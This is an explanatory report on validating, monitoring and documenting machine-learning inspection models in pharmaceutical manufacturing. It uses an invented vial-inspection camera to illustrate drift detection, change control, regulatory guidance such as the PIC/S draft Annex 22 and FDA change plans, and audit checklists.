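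Training a second model with different random choices, or on another part of the data, does not solve the problem. Adelard says the effect of such changes is unpredictable and that incomplete requirements or wrong training data would still affect both versions. A safeguard based on a different physical principle, such as the leak test, is more convincing because it does not depend on lamps, lenses or labels. The plant still has to test it on cracks the camera missed.

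Testing a monitor directly requires a collection of the model's own errors. To show with 95% confidence that the monitor stops at least 80% of them, the plant needs 14 independent errors, all of which the monitor stops. If a camera misses 1.5% of defective vials, the plant would have to test about 930 defective vials to get 14 misses. Dimming the lamp could produce misses sooner, but those errors may be easier or harder for the monitor to catch than the ones that occur naturally. If the plant cannot run this test, its safety case should claim little or no benefit from the monitor.

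### Finding the errors that got through

An inspector can find good vials that the camera wrongly rejected by checking the reject bin. But a defective vial that the camera accepts goes into a box with almost 100,000 others, and nobody looks at it again. The plant's records will therefore show many false rejections and almost no misses, whether or not the camera works well.

Random checks help less than one might expect. If the laboratory examines 500 accepted vials a day, its chance of including at least one of the 3 missed defects is:

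1 − (1 − 500/99,800)³ ≈ 1.5%

At that rate, the laboratory would find a defective vial about once every 67 days, and about 200 defective vials would have left the plant by then. Two months of clean checks are therefore no evidence that the camera still catches 98.5% of defects.

**Seeded defects** give much more information than random checks. The plant can test the camera the way it tested its inspectors, by adding numbered defective vials to normal production. The table compares the two methods over 30 days.

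| Method | Misses found if the camera catches 98.5% | Misses found if it catches 95% |
|---|---|---|
| 500 random accepted vials a day | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| 20 seeded defective vials a day | 9 | 30 |

With seeded vials, the plant would notice the decline within weeks. Seeding also tests the whole line, including the reject arm. But whenever the camera accepts a seeded vial, the line should stop until someone has found it. Seeded vials also represent only the defects the plant already knows about, and scratches from repeated handling can make them easier to recognise.

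**Targeted sampling** means examining the accepted vials that are most likely to be defective, such as those just below the rejection threshold or those filled just before a lamp change. If 500 such vials contained one of the day's 3 misses, this check would find about 67 times as many misses as a random check. It cannot find defective vials that the model accepted with high confidence, so the laboratory should keep some of its daily checks random. The laboratory also has to report the two results separately, because a targeted sample has a much higher share of defects than production does.

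**Later inspection steps** can supply evidence of the camera's errors with little extra work. Every cracked vial that the leak test finds is one that the camera accepted. If the plant links the leak test's results to the camera's photographs by vial number, it can automatically collect examples of cracked vials that the camera missed, though this method doesn't work for other defects.

**Complaint tracing** starts when a hospital reports a defective vial. The plant looks up the vial's number and retrieves the photographs, the score, the software version and the response of each monitor. It can then establish whether the camera missed the defect, the reject arm failed, or the vial broke in transport, although few complaints do not prove that there are few defects. The plant has to keep these records for as long as the medicine is in use. PIC/S asks for logged confidence scores only during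 testing, so a plant that only meets the draft's requirements would lack part of this evidence. Ten photographs of each vial add up to a million a day, so a plant may be tempted to keep only the reduced versions, but engineers could not then check whether a crack disappeared when the software shrank the picture.

There is still little evidence about how such measures work together in real plants. *Operationalizing Responsible AI in MLOps and ML Production* (Nirujan, Paudel and Ginde, 2026) reviews 44 studies of monitoring, auditing and record-keeping for machine learning in use. Many propose a design or prototype, but fewer evaluate one under realistic production conditions or over a long period. The review also finds that existing tools rarely connect warnings during operation with the people responsible and the records an auditor needs.

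Adelard distinguishes controlling an error, which stops it from causing more harm, from correcting it so that it does not happen again. If the daily random check turns up a cracked vial, the plant should first hold back the batch and run seeded vials past the camera. The check would find a cracked vial on 1.5% of days if the camera missed 3 a day, and on about 39% of days if it missed 100. The find may be bad luck, but the seeded vials can show within an hour whether it is. The engineers can then search the stored photographs for similar cracks and examine the vials still in the warehouse.

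## Updates, drift and models that change

When a camera starts missing more defects than it did in its acceptance test, something has often changed since the test. The results in a safety case concern one version of the model, running with one version of the preprocessing software on a line with particular lamps, glass and staff. Drapeau describes a validated state as a claim about continuity. The old evidence stays meaningful only while the current system is closely enough connected to the one the manufacturer tested.

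### Changes that somebody decides on

Paragraph 10.1 of the PIC/S draft Annex 22 requires manufacturers to put the model, the computer system around it and the whole process under change control before use. They must document every change and evaluate whether the model needs retesting. The rule also covers the physical objects the model uses as input, which are the vials in the invented vial camera example. A switch to cheaper glass with a different coating therefore needs an assessment, even if the purchasing department made the decision and the software stayed the same.

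| Change on the invented vial line | Why the old evidence may no longer apply | Possible retest |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the model | The test measured different weights | The full acceptance test, on fresh vials |
| An update alters how the software shrinks pictures | The model receives different pictures | Stored files run through both versions |
| A technician fits a new type of lamp | Cracks reflect light differently | The same defective vials photographed under both lamps |
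| The glass supplier changes its coating | Nobody has tested the camera on this glass | Defective vials made of the new glass |
| Inspectors check flagged vials at the end of the shift instead of at once | The inspectors' measured catch rate came from the old routine | Known defects mixed into the new queue |
| The plant installs the camera on a second line | The test vials all came from the first line | A separate test on the second line |

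The drug company described in Pharmaceutical Online, whose incident-rating tool failed at a packaging site, had no rule for the kind of change in the last row. It has since tightened its change control and now requires a formal change and an assessment before staff use the tool at any site it was not trained on.

A retest can be much smaller than the original test. For the new lamp, the plant can photograph the 300 numbered defective vials from its acceptance test under both lamps. It can reuse these vials because the model is frozen and cannot have learned from them. If the camera catches every vial under the new lamp that it caught under the old one, the plant can be 95% confident that the change makes it miss fewer than about 1% of such defects. Good vials need the same comparison, since a new reflection could cause thousands of false rejections.

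Small losses from successive changes can add up. Suppose the camera catches 98.5% of defects and each of ten changes lowers that rate by 0.4 percentage points, or about one vial in a test of 300. The plant might reasonably tolerate each loss, but the rate would fall to 94.5%, below the 95% criterion. To prevent this, the plant should compare each new state with the original acceptance test, not just with the state before the latest change.

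PIC/S also asks, in paragraph 10.2, for configuration control and effective measures to detect unauthorised changes. The line's computer could calculate the model file's fingerprint at every start and run only if it matches the approved one. An auditor should ask which files the check covers. If the rejection threshold is in a separate settings file, someone can change which vials the camera accepts without altering the model's fingerprint.

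### Monitoring for drift

Gradual changes, such as those caused by an ageing lamp, are called drift. They need monitoring because nobody files a change request for them. Paragraph 10.3 of the draft requires regular monitoring of the model's performance and gives deteriorating light as an example. Paragraph 10.4 requires regular checks that the inputs still fall within the tested range, with defined metrics for drift. PIC/S names no metric or alarm level, so the plant has to choose and justify both.

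The engineers first choose a **reference window**, the period they will compare later inputs with. It should be the period of the acceptance test, because that is when the plant collected its evidence. If the monitor instead compares each month with the previous one, a lamp that loses 1% of its original brightness a month will never look unusual, even after two years, when it has lost 24%. The reference photographs should show ordinary production, not the test set, which contains far more defects.

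Next they need a **distance measure**. A simple one sorts photographs into bands and compares the share in each:

D = ½ Σ |qᵢ − pᵢ|

Here pᵢ is the share of reference photographs in band i, and qᵢ is the share of recent ones. Suppose the engineers choose four brightness bands that each hold 25% of the reference photographs. On a later day, the bands hold 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, from darkest to brightest. D is then ½ × (15 + 5 + 5 + 15) = 20%, so a fifth of the photographs would have to change bands to restore the original shares. This measure cannot detect a change in colour, so the plant also needs measures of colour, sharpness and the model's scores.

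The **alarm threshold** should depend on how much drift the camera can tolerate, as measured by tests on shifted data. A significance test would flag trivial differences every day, because with 100,000 vials in each window, chance alone produces a D of only about 0.3%. The invented camera caught 96% of cracked vials at 70% brightness but only 81% at 55%. The plant can photograph ordinary vials under a lamp at 75%, calculate D, and set the alarm at that value. An alarm then means that the line is nearing the edge of the tested range.

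The plant can estimate the false alarm rate by running the monitor on stored data from, say, 200 normal days. Each added measure raises the rate. If 20 independent measures each have a 1% chance of a false alarm on a given day, at least one will go off on 18% of days, or more than once a week, and staff may stop responding. Averaging over a longer period reduces false alarms but delays real ones. If brightness suddenly drops by 12%, a 30-day average takes ten days to fall by 4%, during which the line fills a million vials.

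Monitoring the inputs is only a substitute for monitoring the errors, which is harder because of **delayed labels**, meaning that the correct answers arrive after the predictions. A hospital that predicts which patients will fall ill within a year has to wait a year to score the prediction. On the vial line, results from seeded defects are available at once, leak test results come later the same day, and complaints may take months. With 20 seeded vials a day, the plant would expect three misses in ten days if the camera still catches 98.5% of defects, and ten if it has declined to 95%. An alarm set at eight misses in ten days would go off falsely about once in 2.4 years, and would detect the decline in a given ten-day period 79% of the time.

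### Harmless drift and invisible harm

An invented example shows why the plant needs both kinds of monitoring. Suppose each vial looks clean, scuffed (with harmless surface marks) or cracked, and the camera correctly accepts clean and scuffed vials and rejects cracked ones.

| Daily vials | Look clean | Look scuffed | Look cracked | D | Defective vials accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| During the acceptance test | 98,800 | 1,000 | 200 | – | 0 |
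| After a conveyor change | 94,800 | 5,000 | 200 | 4% | 0 |
| After a change at the glassworks | 98,800 | 1,000 | 200 | 0% | 100 |

The new conveyor rubs the vials together and causes five times as many scuffs. The inputs have drifted, but every decision is still right. The glassworks then starts cooling its glass faster, which makes it more brittle. Of the 1,000 marks that look like scuffs, 100 now go through the wall of the vial. This is concept shift, in which the right answer for the same photograph changes. D stays at zero, although 100 leaking vials a day now pass inspection.

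No measure based on the photographs could detect the glassworks' change. The leak test would reveal it within hours if somebody compared its results with the camera's decisions. The plant should therefore collect labels in response to an input alarm, but it should also collect them when there is no alarm.

### Three ways to regulate change

Regulators and researchers have proposed different answers to what should happen when engineers have a better model.

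| Regime | What may change | Who approves an update |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen models (draft Annex 22) | Nothing during use; the manufacturer assesses and retests a new version | The manufacturer, subject to inspection |
| Pre-authorised updates (FDA) | Whatever the approved plan describes | The FDA, once, when it reviews the plan |
| Continuous assurance (research proposals) | Any part, if the updated evidence still meets a fixed policy | Software that applies the policy |

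Frozen models are the easiest to audit. The inspector can check that the model on the line is the one in the test report, and the model can't have learned anything since that would make the test results out of date. The draft bars learning during use, but the vial plant can still retrain the camera's model and test the new version.

The objection to freezing a model is that the conditions around it still change. If each retest needs 300 new defective vials and months of work, a plant may keep using a camera with a known weakness on new glass while a better version awaits retesting. The lamps, glass and staff can also change while the model stays fixed, so a frozen model needs as much drift monitoring as any other.

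**Pre-authorised updates** reduce that delay for medical devices. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), final guidance from August 2025, recommends that a maker submit its plan with the application to sell the device. Once the agency has accepted the plan, the maker can carry out the listed changes without a new submission for each. A plan has three parts, illustrated here as if the vial camera were a medical device:

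- **The planned modifications.** The maker will retrain the model up to twice a year on new photographs of the three existing products. New products and new types of defect are outside the plan.
- **The method for developing, validating and implementing them.** Each version must pass a test on 300 fresh defective vials with at most eight misses, and the maker keeps the old version ready in case the new one fails in use.
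- **An assessment of their impact.** Retraining could improve results on particles and make the camera worse at faint cracks, so the maker tests each defect type separately.

This approach makes the maker set the acceptance criteria before it knows how the new version performs. The main objection is that nobody can list changes they have not foreseen. Repeated updates also give bad versions more chances to pass. A camera that catches exactly 95% of defects has a 3.4% chance of passing the test in this plan, but if ten successive versions were all that weak, there would be a 29% chance that at least one passed. An auditor should therefore ask whether the plan limits the number of updates or tightens the test as they accumulate.

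A plan can also specify what the maker must monitor after each update. Members of the National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare, a British advisory body, agreed on the need to consider how to build post-market surveillance into such plans (*Summary Minutes Sixth Meeting of National Commission*, 2026).

**Continuous assurance** would update the safety case itself as evidence arrives. Zhao, in *Composable Assurance for AI Alignment*, proposes writing each safety claim as a record that software can read. The record describes the claim in words and lists the property, the metric, the measured value and the conditions under which the claim holds. It also contains the model's fingerprint and a link to the test log, so a result for one version cannot be reused for the next unnoticed. When engineers change or combine components, rules determine which claims still apply. An automatic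 check then replaces human approval and blocks any release that breaks the safety policy.

The case for this is that some software teams release new models every week or even every day, which Zhao argues is too fast for a certification process that takes years. The fingerprint is useful however often a model changes, and the vial plant could add one to every test report now.

The objection is that the gate is only as good as its rules. Zhao's example of a conservative rule is to give two models that vote together the lower of their two robustness scores, so 0.8 and 0.6 become 0.6. Suppose two vial cameras catch 80% and 60% of defects, and the line rejects a vial only when both flag it. If they miss different vials, the line catches as few as 40% of defects. A person who knew how the reject arm worked might notice the mistake, but the gate would apply the rule every time. Monitoring the wrong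 quantity causes a similar problem. After the change at the glassworks, a safety case that depended on D would show full confidence while leaking vials left the line. Zhao demonstrates the method with a prototype and one case study, so its value in a working plant is still unknown.

The vial plant can combine the strengths of these regimes by freezing the model between releases, writing the test for the next release in advance, and letting the monitors stop the line automatically. Only a person should be able to restart the line, because a false all-clear could harm a patient, which is worse than losing some production to a false alarm.

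### The British proposals for healthcare AI

The Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA), the British regulator, set up the National Commission in September 2025. It took evidence from more than 12,000 people and published its recommendations on 10 September 2026. MHRA's *Independent Commission led by NHS doctors sets out blueprint* (2026) summarises the main ones:

- **Staged authorisation.** Hospitals would first use a new model under close supervision and tight limits, like a learner driver with L-plates. It would get fuller authorisation after showing that it works safely in practice.
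- **Continuous monitoring** in real use throughout a device's working life, instead of a single approval.
- **Public safety information.** Anyone could look up a particular AI device and its reported incidents.
- **Stronger enforcement powers** for the MHRA.

HTN's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI recommendations for shared responsibility* adds that the MHRA should provide ways to manage and authorise changes in advance, much as the FDA does. Makers would report on performance more regularly and could face fines for breaking the law. Contracts between makers and hospitals would state who controls which risks, so front-line staff do not carry all the responsibility after a device arrives.

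The government accepted all 44 recommendations on 6 October, according to MHRA's *Government Response to the National Commission's Recommendations on the Regulation of AI* (2026). The government has set out first steps, but acceptance does not by itself change the law or give hospitals the staff for the monitoring. Jennifer Dixon of the Health Foundation, the Commission's research partner, called hospitals' capacity for this work the real test.

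Staged authorisation can expose a model's weaknesses before it is widely used. Before hundreds of hospitals adopted the first Epic sepsis model, a supervised first stage at a few hospitals could have shown how many cases it missed. But the supervisors would have had to establish independently which patients had sepsis, because the alerts alone would not have shown the missed cases. To be a meaningful test, the first stage also needs enough patients and a pass mark fixed in advance.

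The recommendations cover healthcare, so they would not apply to the vial line. Neil Lawrence, who chaired the Commission's technology group, argued that a single approval is not enough for generative AI in particular, because it can behave differently across circumstances and change after deployment. Medicines regulators face the same difficulty.

### Generative models and models that suppliers update

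In the draft Annex 22, PIC/S requires models in critical applications to be static and to give identical outputs for identical inputs. It therefore bars generative AI, which produces text, images or other content, from those applications. The ban covers large language models, which write by repeatedly choosing a likely next word. In non-critical work, qualified staff may use generative AI if they take responsibility for checking that the output is suitable.

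Drapeau explains why several of the draft's controls are hard to apply to language models. A manufacturer that asks a model why it classified an incident as minor gets more generated text, which may not describe how the model reached its answer. A threshold on next-word probability may fail to flag a confident error, because that probability doesn't measure how likely the statement is to be true. The supplier may also change the weights, the built-in instructions or the safety filters on its own schedule, and the plant can't assess changes it cannot see.

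A contract can solve part of this problem by requiring the supplier to keep a fixed version available and to give notice before withdrawing it. The plant can also send the same 300 cases to the model every day and compare the answers. If an update alters the answers to 1% of cases, this check has about a 95% chance of including at least one of them. When the answers also vary by chance, the plant has to repeat each case many times to tell an update from ordinary variation. The check can't detect changes in kinds of case that are absent from the 300.

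At a meeting in February 2026, trade associations asked regulators for a more flexible approach that would allow generative AI in critical applications if a robust risk-based framework supports it (EMA, 2026). Regulators replied that they had no position yet and would pass the comments to the team revising the annex.

The mid-2026 workshop addressed that request through questions about guardrails, which are controls that check or restrict what a model does. The questions in EMA's *Good manufacturing practice* include how to validate adaptive models, how guardrails can stay effective when the underlying model changes, and how manufacturers can track suppliers' changes to cloud services. EMA also asked whether some critical decisions are unsuitable for these models even with guardrails. According to EMA's *Draft agenda Annex 22 Expert Workshop* (2026), industry associations led the sessions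 on all six topics. Their members know the practical constraints but also want to use the technology, so the drafting group has reason to ask for test results as well as opinions.

The annex is still a draft, so the ban is not final. Drapeau takes the workshop as a sign that regulators are willing to reconsider the ban, but leaves open whether they will relax it. A manufacturer planning a critical use now should assume that the ban may remain.

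Manufacturers are also responsible for AI output under existing rules. Drapeau reports that in April 2026 the FDA sent a drug manufacturer a warning letter with a separate subsection on inappropriate use of AI. The company had used AI-generated specifications and master production records without adequate review by its quality unit.

### Is identical output evidence of robustness?

The draft's rule on identical outputs establishes repeatability, which is different from robustness. A camera that accepts every vial gives identical outputs for identical inputs but catches no defects.

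A production line also never supplies exactly the same input twice. In the two-pixel model used earlier to explain formal proofs, the score is 3a − 2b + 0.1, and the model rejects a vial if the score is above zero. A cracked vial with a = 0.31 and b = 0.50 scores 0.03, so the model rejects it. In a second photograph of the same vial, slight lamp flicker changes the values to a = 0.30 and b = 0.51. The score is now −0.02, so the model accepts the vial. The model always gives the same output for the same input, but a change of 0.01 in each pixel reverses its decision about this vial.

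A model can also be robust without being repeatable. For example, a model might catch 99% of cracked vials at every lamp brightness from 70% to 100% but miss the other 1% at random, so it may give two different answers for the same photograph. Drapeau points out that drug makers already validate variable processes, such as potency tests that use living cells, by measuring the variation and keeping it within limits.

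Repetition can reduce random errors. If a model is wrong about a photograph 10% of the time, purely at random, the majority answer from five attempts will be wrong less than 1% of the time. A deterministic model that misses a crack in the photograph will miss it in all five. Language models gain less from repetition than this calculation suggests, because many of their errors come from what they learned and recur in most attempts.

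Repeatability is still worth requiring because it lets the plant replay stored photographs after a software update, confirm that the installed model matches the tested one, and reproduce the decision behind a complaint. Engineers can often make a language model's output much more repeatable by having it always choose the most likely word, but this doesn't make it more accurate. If a plant offers a repeatability result as evidence of robustness, the auditor should ask it to photograph the same defective vials several times, on different days and under different lamps, and count how many decisions change.

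## Documenting answers for regulatory review

Most reviewers have to judge tests from records after the tests are over. A written answer is checkable if someone who was not present can find the records behind it, repeat the important steps and catch any errors. "We tested the camera thoroughly under realistic conditions" is not checkable, because no record could show it to be false.

### What makes an answer checkable

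Paragraph 7.2 of the PIC/S draft Annex 22 requires manufacturers to approve a test plan before the test begins. The plan must summarise the intended use, state the metrics and acceptance criteria, identify the test data, list every step and describe how to calculate the metrics. The calculation matters because the same results can give different scores. In the invented example of the vial camera under an old lamp, the catch rate was 97% or 75% depending on how the plant counted abstentions. If the plan doesn't specify the formula, engineers can choose one after seeing the results.

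An approval date is good evidence only if nobody can alter it. The vial plant can keep the plan in a system that records the approval time automatically and that the engineers cannot edit. An auditor can then compare the approval time with the time of the first test result.

Each important choice also needs a reason. Team-NB and IG-NB ask device makers to justify the number of records, the ratio used to split the data and the final choice of model. A useful reason explains why the maker rejected an alternative. A reviewer can check a reason like this one: "We tested 124 cracked vials and allowed two misses, because a camera that catches 99% of cracks then has an 87% chance of passing. With 59 vials and no misses allowed, its chance would be 55%."

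The record must also identify exactly what the plant tested. In sections 6.3.4 and 6.4.4 of their questionnaire, Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the maker keeps the data sets, the preprocessing software, and the model or its training code under version control. They also ask for a record of the hyperparameters, the settings that engineers choose before training. Separately, they ask how the maker ensures that the delivered product contains exactly the intended files in the intended version.

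Team-NB and IG-NB then ask whether the maker can reproduce its test results. The answer should say whether this means rerunning the test or retraining the model. Running the stored test photographs through the frozen model again should give identical decisions. Retraining on the same data may give a slightly different model, because training involves random choices. The rerun is the check to demand during a visit. At the invented line's normal speed, it takes less than six minutes for 124 vials at three lamp brightnesses.

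Access logs for the test data support the claim that developers never saw that data. PIC/S requires manufacturers to keep these logs with the test documentation (paragraph 7.4).

Paragraph 7.3 requires the manufacturer to document, investigate and "fully justify" any departure from the test plan, failure to meet the criteria, or failure to use all the test data. A reader could take this to mean that a plant may use a model that failed its test if the explanation is good enough. The safer reading is that the plant must explain the failure, then either improve the model or narrow its intended use, and run a new test in both cases.

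Finally, the record needs to name the people who approved each decision. PIC/S makes a process expert responsible for the acceptance criteria and requires an expert to be involved in the test plan. Team-NB and IG-NB ask for a list of every role that involves AI, the skills each role needs, and training records for the people who hold it. An entry such as "The data science team approved the threshold" does not identify anyone an auditor can question. An auditor can ask a named approver to explain the threshold, and an approver who cannot explain it probably signed without reviewing it.

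### How long to keep the records

PIC/S asks manufacturers to keep the test documentation, the test data and, where relevant, the physical test objects. For the vial plant, this means storing the defective vials so that an auditor can check a disputed label. The plant also needs the photographs and laboratory results from the time of the test, because a crack can grow in storage and a particle can dissolve.

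The draft sets no retention period for test records. Existing EU rules require manufacturers to keep a batch's records until one year after the batch expires or five years after its certification, whichever is later. The camera's test supports the release of every batch the camera inspects, so it makes sense to keep the test records as long as those of the last such batch. If the plant uses the camera for eight years and the medicine lasts three, the test records would be kept for about 13 years. The European Commission is also revising the chapter on documentation, together with Annex 22, to make risk management central to how manufacturers govern their data.

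EU law generally requires medical device makers to keep technical documentation for at least ten years after they sell the last device, or 15 for implants. In that time, staff leave and old software stops running. Team-NB and IG-NB therefore ask how makers protect documentation against loss, as well as how long they keep it. The vial plant could store a complete copy of the test software with its libraries and rerun the test once a year, so that it discovers any failure while someone can still repair it.

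Patients may withdraw consent for the use of their data, and Team-NB and IG-NB ask whether the maker has a procedure for this. If a maker has to delete three of 500 test images, nobody can reproduce the original score exactly. The maker can record how many images it deleted and when, and recalculate the score without them, so that a reviewer knows why the two scores differ.

### The FDA's submission contents and model card

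In its draft guidance on AI-enabled devices, the FDA arranges a marketing application under headings that match the life of a product:

- device description
- user interface and labelling
- risk assessment
- data management
- model description and development
- validation
- performance monitoring
- cybersecurity
- a public summary of the submission

Appendices include a table of recommended documents and an example model card, which is a short standard summary of a model's purpose, data, performance and limits. Another appendix shows a model card inside the public summary of a 510(k), an application in which a maker argues that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on sale.

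A model card is useful to someone deciding whether a device suits their hospital, but it is a poor substitute for the test report. Suppose the card for the invented vial camera gave a catch rate of 97%. A reader could interpret that figure only if the card also gave the number of vials tested, the lamp and glass used, and the model version. An auditor would still need the test records to check it.

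The guidance is still a draft. The FDA has put the final version on the B-list of its guidance agenda, which is for documents the agency intends to publish if it has the resources. Makers can use the headings now but should record which version they followed.

### Following one claim through the file

Auditors often test a file by picking one claim and following it through every record. This trace is for the invented vial camera.

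| Step | What the record states | What the auditor checks |
|---|---|---|
| Hazard, 14 January | A cracked vial passes inspection, and bacteria enter the medicine | Whether a requirement refers to this hazard |
| Requirement, 2 February | The camera rejects at least 95% of cracked vials at 70% to 100% lamp brightness, with 95% confidence | Where 95% and 70% come from |
| Test plan, 20 April | 124 cracked vials, one from each of 124 batches, at three brightnesses, with at most two misses at each | Whether approval came before the first result |
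| Result, 11 May | No misses at 100% brightness, one at 85% and one at 70% | Whether the stored photographs give the same decisions |
| Deviation, 11 May | Vial 87 broke before the run at 70% | How the plant counted it |
| Residual risk, 29 May | The camera and the leak test together may miss up to one cracked vial every ten days | Who accepted this, and why |

The auditor starts with the numbers in the requirement. To justify the 95% figure, the plant needs a separate measurement of how often its inspectors catch cracks, because their 95% rate across all defects may not hold for cracks. In this example, inspectors caught 180 of 200 cracked vials that the plant had hidden in ordinary shifts, so their true rate is unlikely to exceed 94%. The lower limit for brightness is based on the oldest lamp, which had fallen to 74% according to the maintenance log.

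The broken vial could have decided the result. The test plan stated that any vial without photographs counts as a miss, so the camera has two misses at 70% brightness, including the broken vial, and just passes. If it had missed two other vials instead of one, counting the broken vial would have made it fail. Without a rule in the plan, the auditor could not tell whether the plant would still have counted the vial as a miss if that meant failing.

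To estimate the residual risk, the plant assumes ten cracked vials a day. If the camera misses at most 5% of them, no more than one every two days reaches the leak test. In a separate trial, the leak test found all 14 cracked vials that the camera had missed, which supports a claim that it catches at least 80% of such vials. At most one cracked vial every ten days then gets past both, or about 37 a year among 36.5 million vials. Each limit has 95% confidence, so the plant can be at least 90% confident that both hold. The head of quality signs the acceptance of this risk and gives a reason, for example that the inspectors and the leak test together let through more cracked vials than the camera and the leak test do.

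An auditor should also start with a physical object and trace it back through the records. For example, they might take vial 43 from the store, read the number on the glass, and find its photographs and the laboratory result that shows it is cracked. They should then check that its batch is not in the list of training batches. This catches faults that a review of the documents alone would miss, such as a vial that exists only in a spreadsheet.

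### The consolidated checklist

The questions in this table apply to most models in a physical process, and the vial line serves as the example. The fourth column lists answers that sound relevant but would not let an auditor tell a sound model from a faulty one.

| Area | Question | Evidence that answers it | Evidence that does not | Record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preprocessing | Does the model receive the same kind of input in the test as in use? | Raw production files run through both programs, with the outputs compared after each step | A written procedure that both programs follow | Replay report with software versions |
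| Preprocessing | Could test data have reached the developers or the training set? | Lists of vials and batches with no overlap, and an access log as old as the data | "We split the data at random" | Split code, lists and access log |
| Preprocessing | Are the labels right? | A second method applied to the same vials | Labellers' training certificates | Each labeller's decisions and the laboratory results |
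| Preprocessing | What did the plant leave out of the test? | A rule that predates the results, and scores with and without the excluded vials | "We removed unusable images" | Exclusion log and raw files |
| Structural assumptions | What must hold for the output to be valid? | A test and a warning signal for each assumption, or an explicit "none" | A list of assumptions that nobody tested | Assumptions register |
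| Structural assumptions | Does the model use a shortcut? | Results after exchanging the suspected cue between good and defective vials | Heat maps of a few chosen vials | Report of the exchange, with all results |
| Structural assumptions | Do the model's decisions distort later training data? | The origin of each new training example, and a sample of accepted vials | A good score on data from the same period | Data-source record |
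| Test sufficiency | Did the plant fix the pass mark before the test? | A time stamp that the engineers cannot change | Criteria that first appear in the test report | Approved test plan |
| Test sufficiency | Could an inadequate model have passed by luck? | The number of independent examples and the chance of a false pass | A high score without a sample size | Calculation in the test plan |
| Test sufficiency | How many times did the plant run the test? | A log of every run, including failures | The final report alone | Test-run log |
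| Test sufficiency | Does the model pass in every important subgroup? | A separate result for each subgroup | A good average | Results by subgroup |
| Shifted data | Why did the plant test these shifts? | A link from each hazard to a test, with severity based on plant records | A list of tests that the model passed | Hazard-to-test table |
| Shifted data | Does a staged shift resemble the real one? | The same vials under staged and real conditions | Realistic-looking simulated images | Comparison report |
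| Shifted data | What happens outside the tested range? | A demonstration that the line stops | A warning in the manual | Record of the stop test |
| Error capture | Does the monitor stop the model's own errors? | Its catch rate on vials that the model missed | Its catch rate on all defective vials | List of model errors and monitor responses |
| Error capture | Do reviewers notice wrong outputs? | The share of planted errors they find | A signature on every output | Review log, including overruled decisions |
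| Error capture | How would the plant learn of missed defects? | Results from seeded defects and later inspection steps | A low number of complaints | Log of known misses and how each came to light |
| Change | Is the installed model the tested one? | Matching fingerprints for the model, settings and preprocessing | A version name on the screen | Configuration record |
| Change | Did someone assess every change? | A retest, or a reason for not retesting that refers to the original results | "Minor change, no impact" | Change-control record |
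| Change | Would the plant notice gradual change? | Alarm levels based on tests, and responses to past alarms | A dashboard | Monitoring log |

An auditor with only a morning should first ask who had access to the test data, how many times the test was run, and which model is installed. If test vials were in the training set, or if the line runs a different model from the one tested, good answers to most of the other questions lose their value.

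### What reviewers find in practice

The TÜV AUSTRIA auditors found weaknesses at every stage of development. Besides recurring leakage and poorly defined domains, Schweighofer and colleagues report inconsistent documentation across groups, parts of the technical file for which nobody was accountable, and documents with no change history. Without that history, an auditor cannot tell whether an acceptance criterion was 95% from the start or was lowered to 95% after the model failed to reach 97%.

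The auditors also found faults in the reasoning behind the records. Some developers could not explain why they had used a deep neural network when a simpler method might have been enough. Some examined the cases where the model did well and overlooked those where it did badly. Others found systematic weaknesses in unusual cases but ignored them because the overall score looked sufficient. Some systems kept no log of when the fallback took over, so nobody could use those events to trace errors. Schweighofer and colleagues give no counts, so their list does not show how common these faults are.

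Public evidence about medical devices is often thin as well. In *Not All AI Health Tools with Regulatory Authorization Are Clinically Validated* (2024), Sammy Chouffani El Fassi and colleagues found no published clinical validation data for 226 (43%) of the 521 FDA-authorised devices they examined. Makers may have given the FDA evidence that they did not publish, but a hospital choosing among those 226 devices could not check it for itself.

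*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), by Tinglong Dai of Johns Hopkins University and colleagues, covers 950 authorised devices. Sixty of them accounted for 182 recalls, most commonly for diagnostic or measurement errors. About 43% of the recalls came within a year of authorisation. A recall requires someone to notice and report a fault, so a device without recalls may be safe or may have had little scrutiny. Recalls can also concern parts of a device other than its AI.

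Britain's medicines regulator, the MHRA, has tried to settle some evidence problems before makers apply. In its AI Airlock, a regulatory sandbox that opened in 2024, makers and regulators work through difficult cases together. The first products included a tool that drafts the conclusions of radiology reports and another that answers clinicians' questions from national guidelines. Such tools produce text instead of an "accept" or "reject", so a maker must define what counts as a wrong answer before it can write an acceptance criterion.

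Enforcement over AI in medicines manufacturing has barely begun. The law firm Morgan Lewis's *FDA’s Warning Letter Suggests Growing Scrutiny of AI Overreliance* (2026) notes that earlier FDA warning letters on AI concerned whether a product was a regulated medical device. The 2 April 2026 letter that Drapeau described concerns how a company used AI to run its own production.

FDA's *Purolea Cosmetics Lab* (2026) describes a small Michigan maker of homeopathic drugs that had used AI agents to write product specifications, procedures and production records. Inspectors found that the company had distributed drugs without process validation, which the law requires to show that a process reliably makes an acceptable product. The owner replied that she had not known of the requirement because the AI agent never told her. The agency cited the company for failing to review the AI's documents. If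 the company resumes production, an authorised person from its quality unit must review and clear any AI output used for that work.

In the letter, the FDA called the company's reply inadequate because it came without supporting documents or adequate evidence of corrective action. That objection is relevant to a vial camera too. The letter is otherwise of little use for predicting how the agency would judge one, because the company would have been in serious trouble even without AI. The FDA also found insects and filth in the building and drugs released without microbiological tests.

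### Models bought from suppliers

Paragraph 2.2 of the PIC/S draft requires a plant to hold and review the documentation even if it buys its camera from a supplier. Team-NB and IG-NB take the same approach to device makers that outsource development, and expect them to submit the documents when they apply for certification. They also ask makers that start from a pretrained model to explain why its earlier training suits the task.

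The Michigan case involved a similar problem with ingredients. The company had relied on its suppliers' certificates of analysis, which report a supplier's own test results, without periodically checking that those results were reliable. The FDA regards contractors as extensions of the manufacturer and holds the owner responsible whatever the contract says. The plant should treat a camera supplier's test report like a certificate of analysis. It can use the report, but has to confirm it with its own tests.

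Before buying, the invented vial plant should obtain a description of the training data, the supplier's test plan and full results, the known weaknesses, and a list of the software the camera needs. The contract should secure what the plant will need later:

- **Access for inspectors.** The supplier shows its records to the plant and to regulators on request, under a confidentiality agreement if necessary.
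- **Notice of faults elsewhere.** If the camera misses a type of crack at another customer's plant, the supplier reports it within a fixed number of days.
- **Control of versions.** The supplier changes nothing without the plant's agreement and provides a fingerprint of every file it installs.
- **Protection of the test vials.** The supplier may not photograph them or train on the plant's test results.
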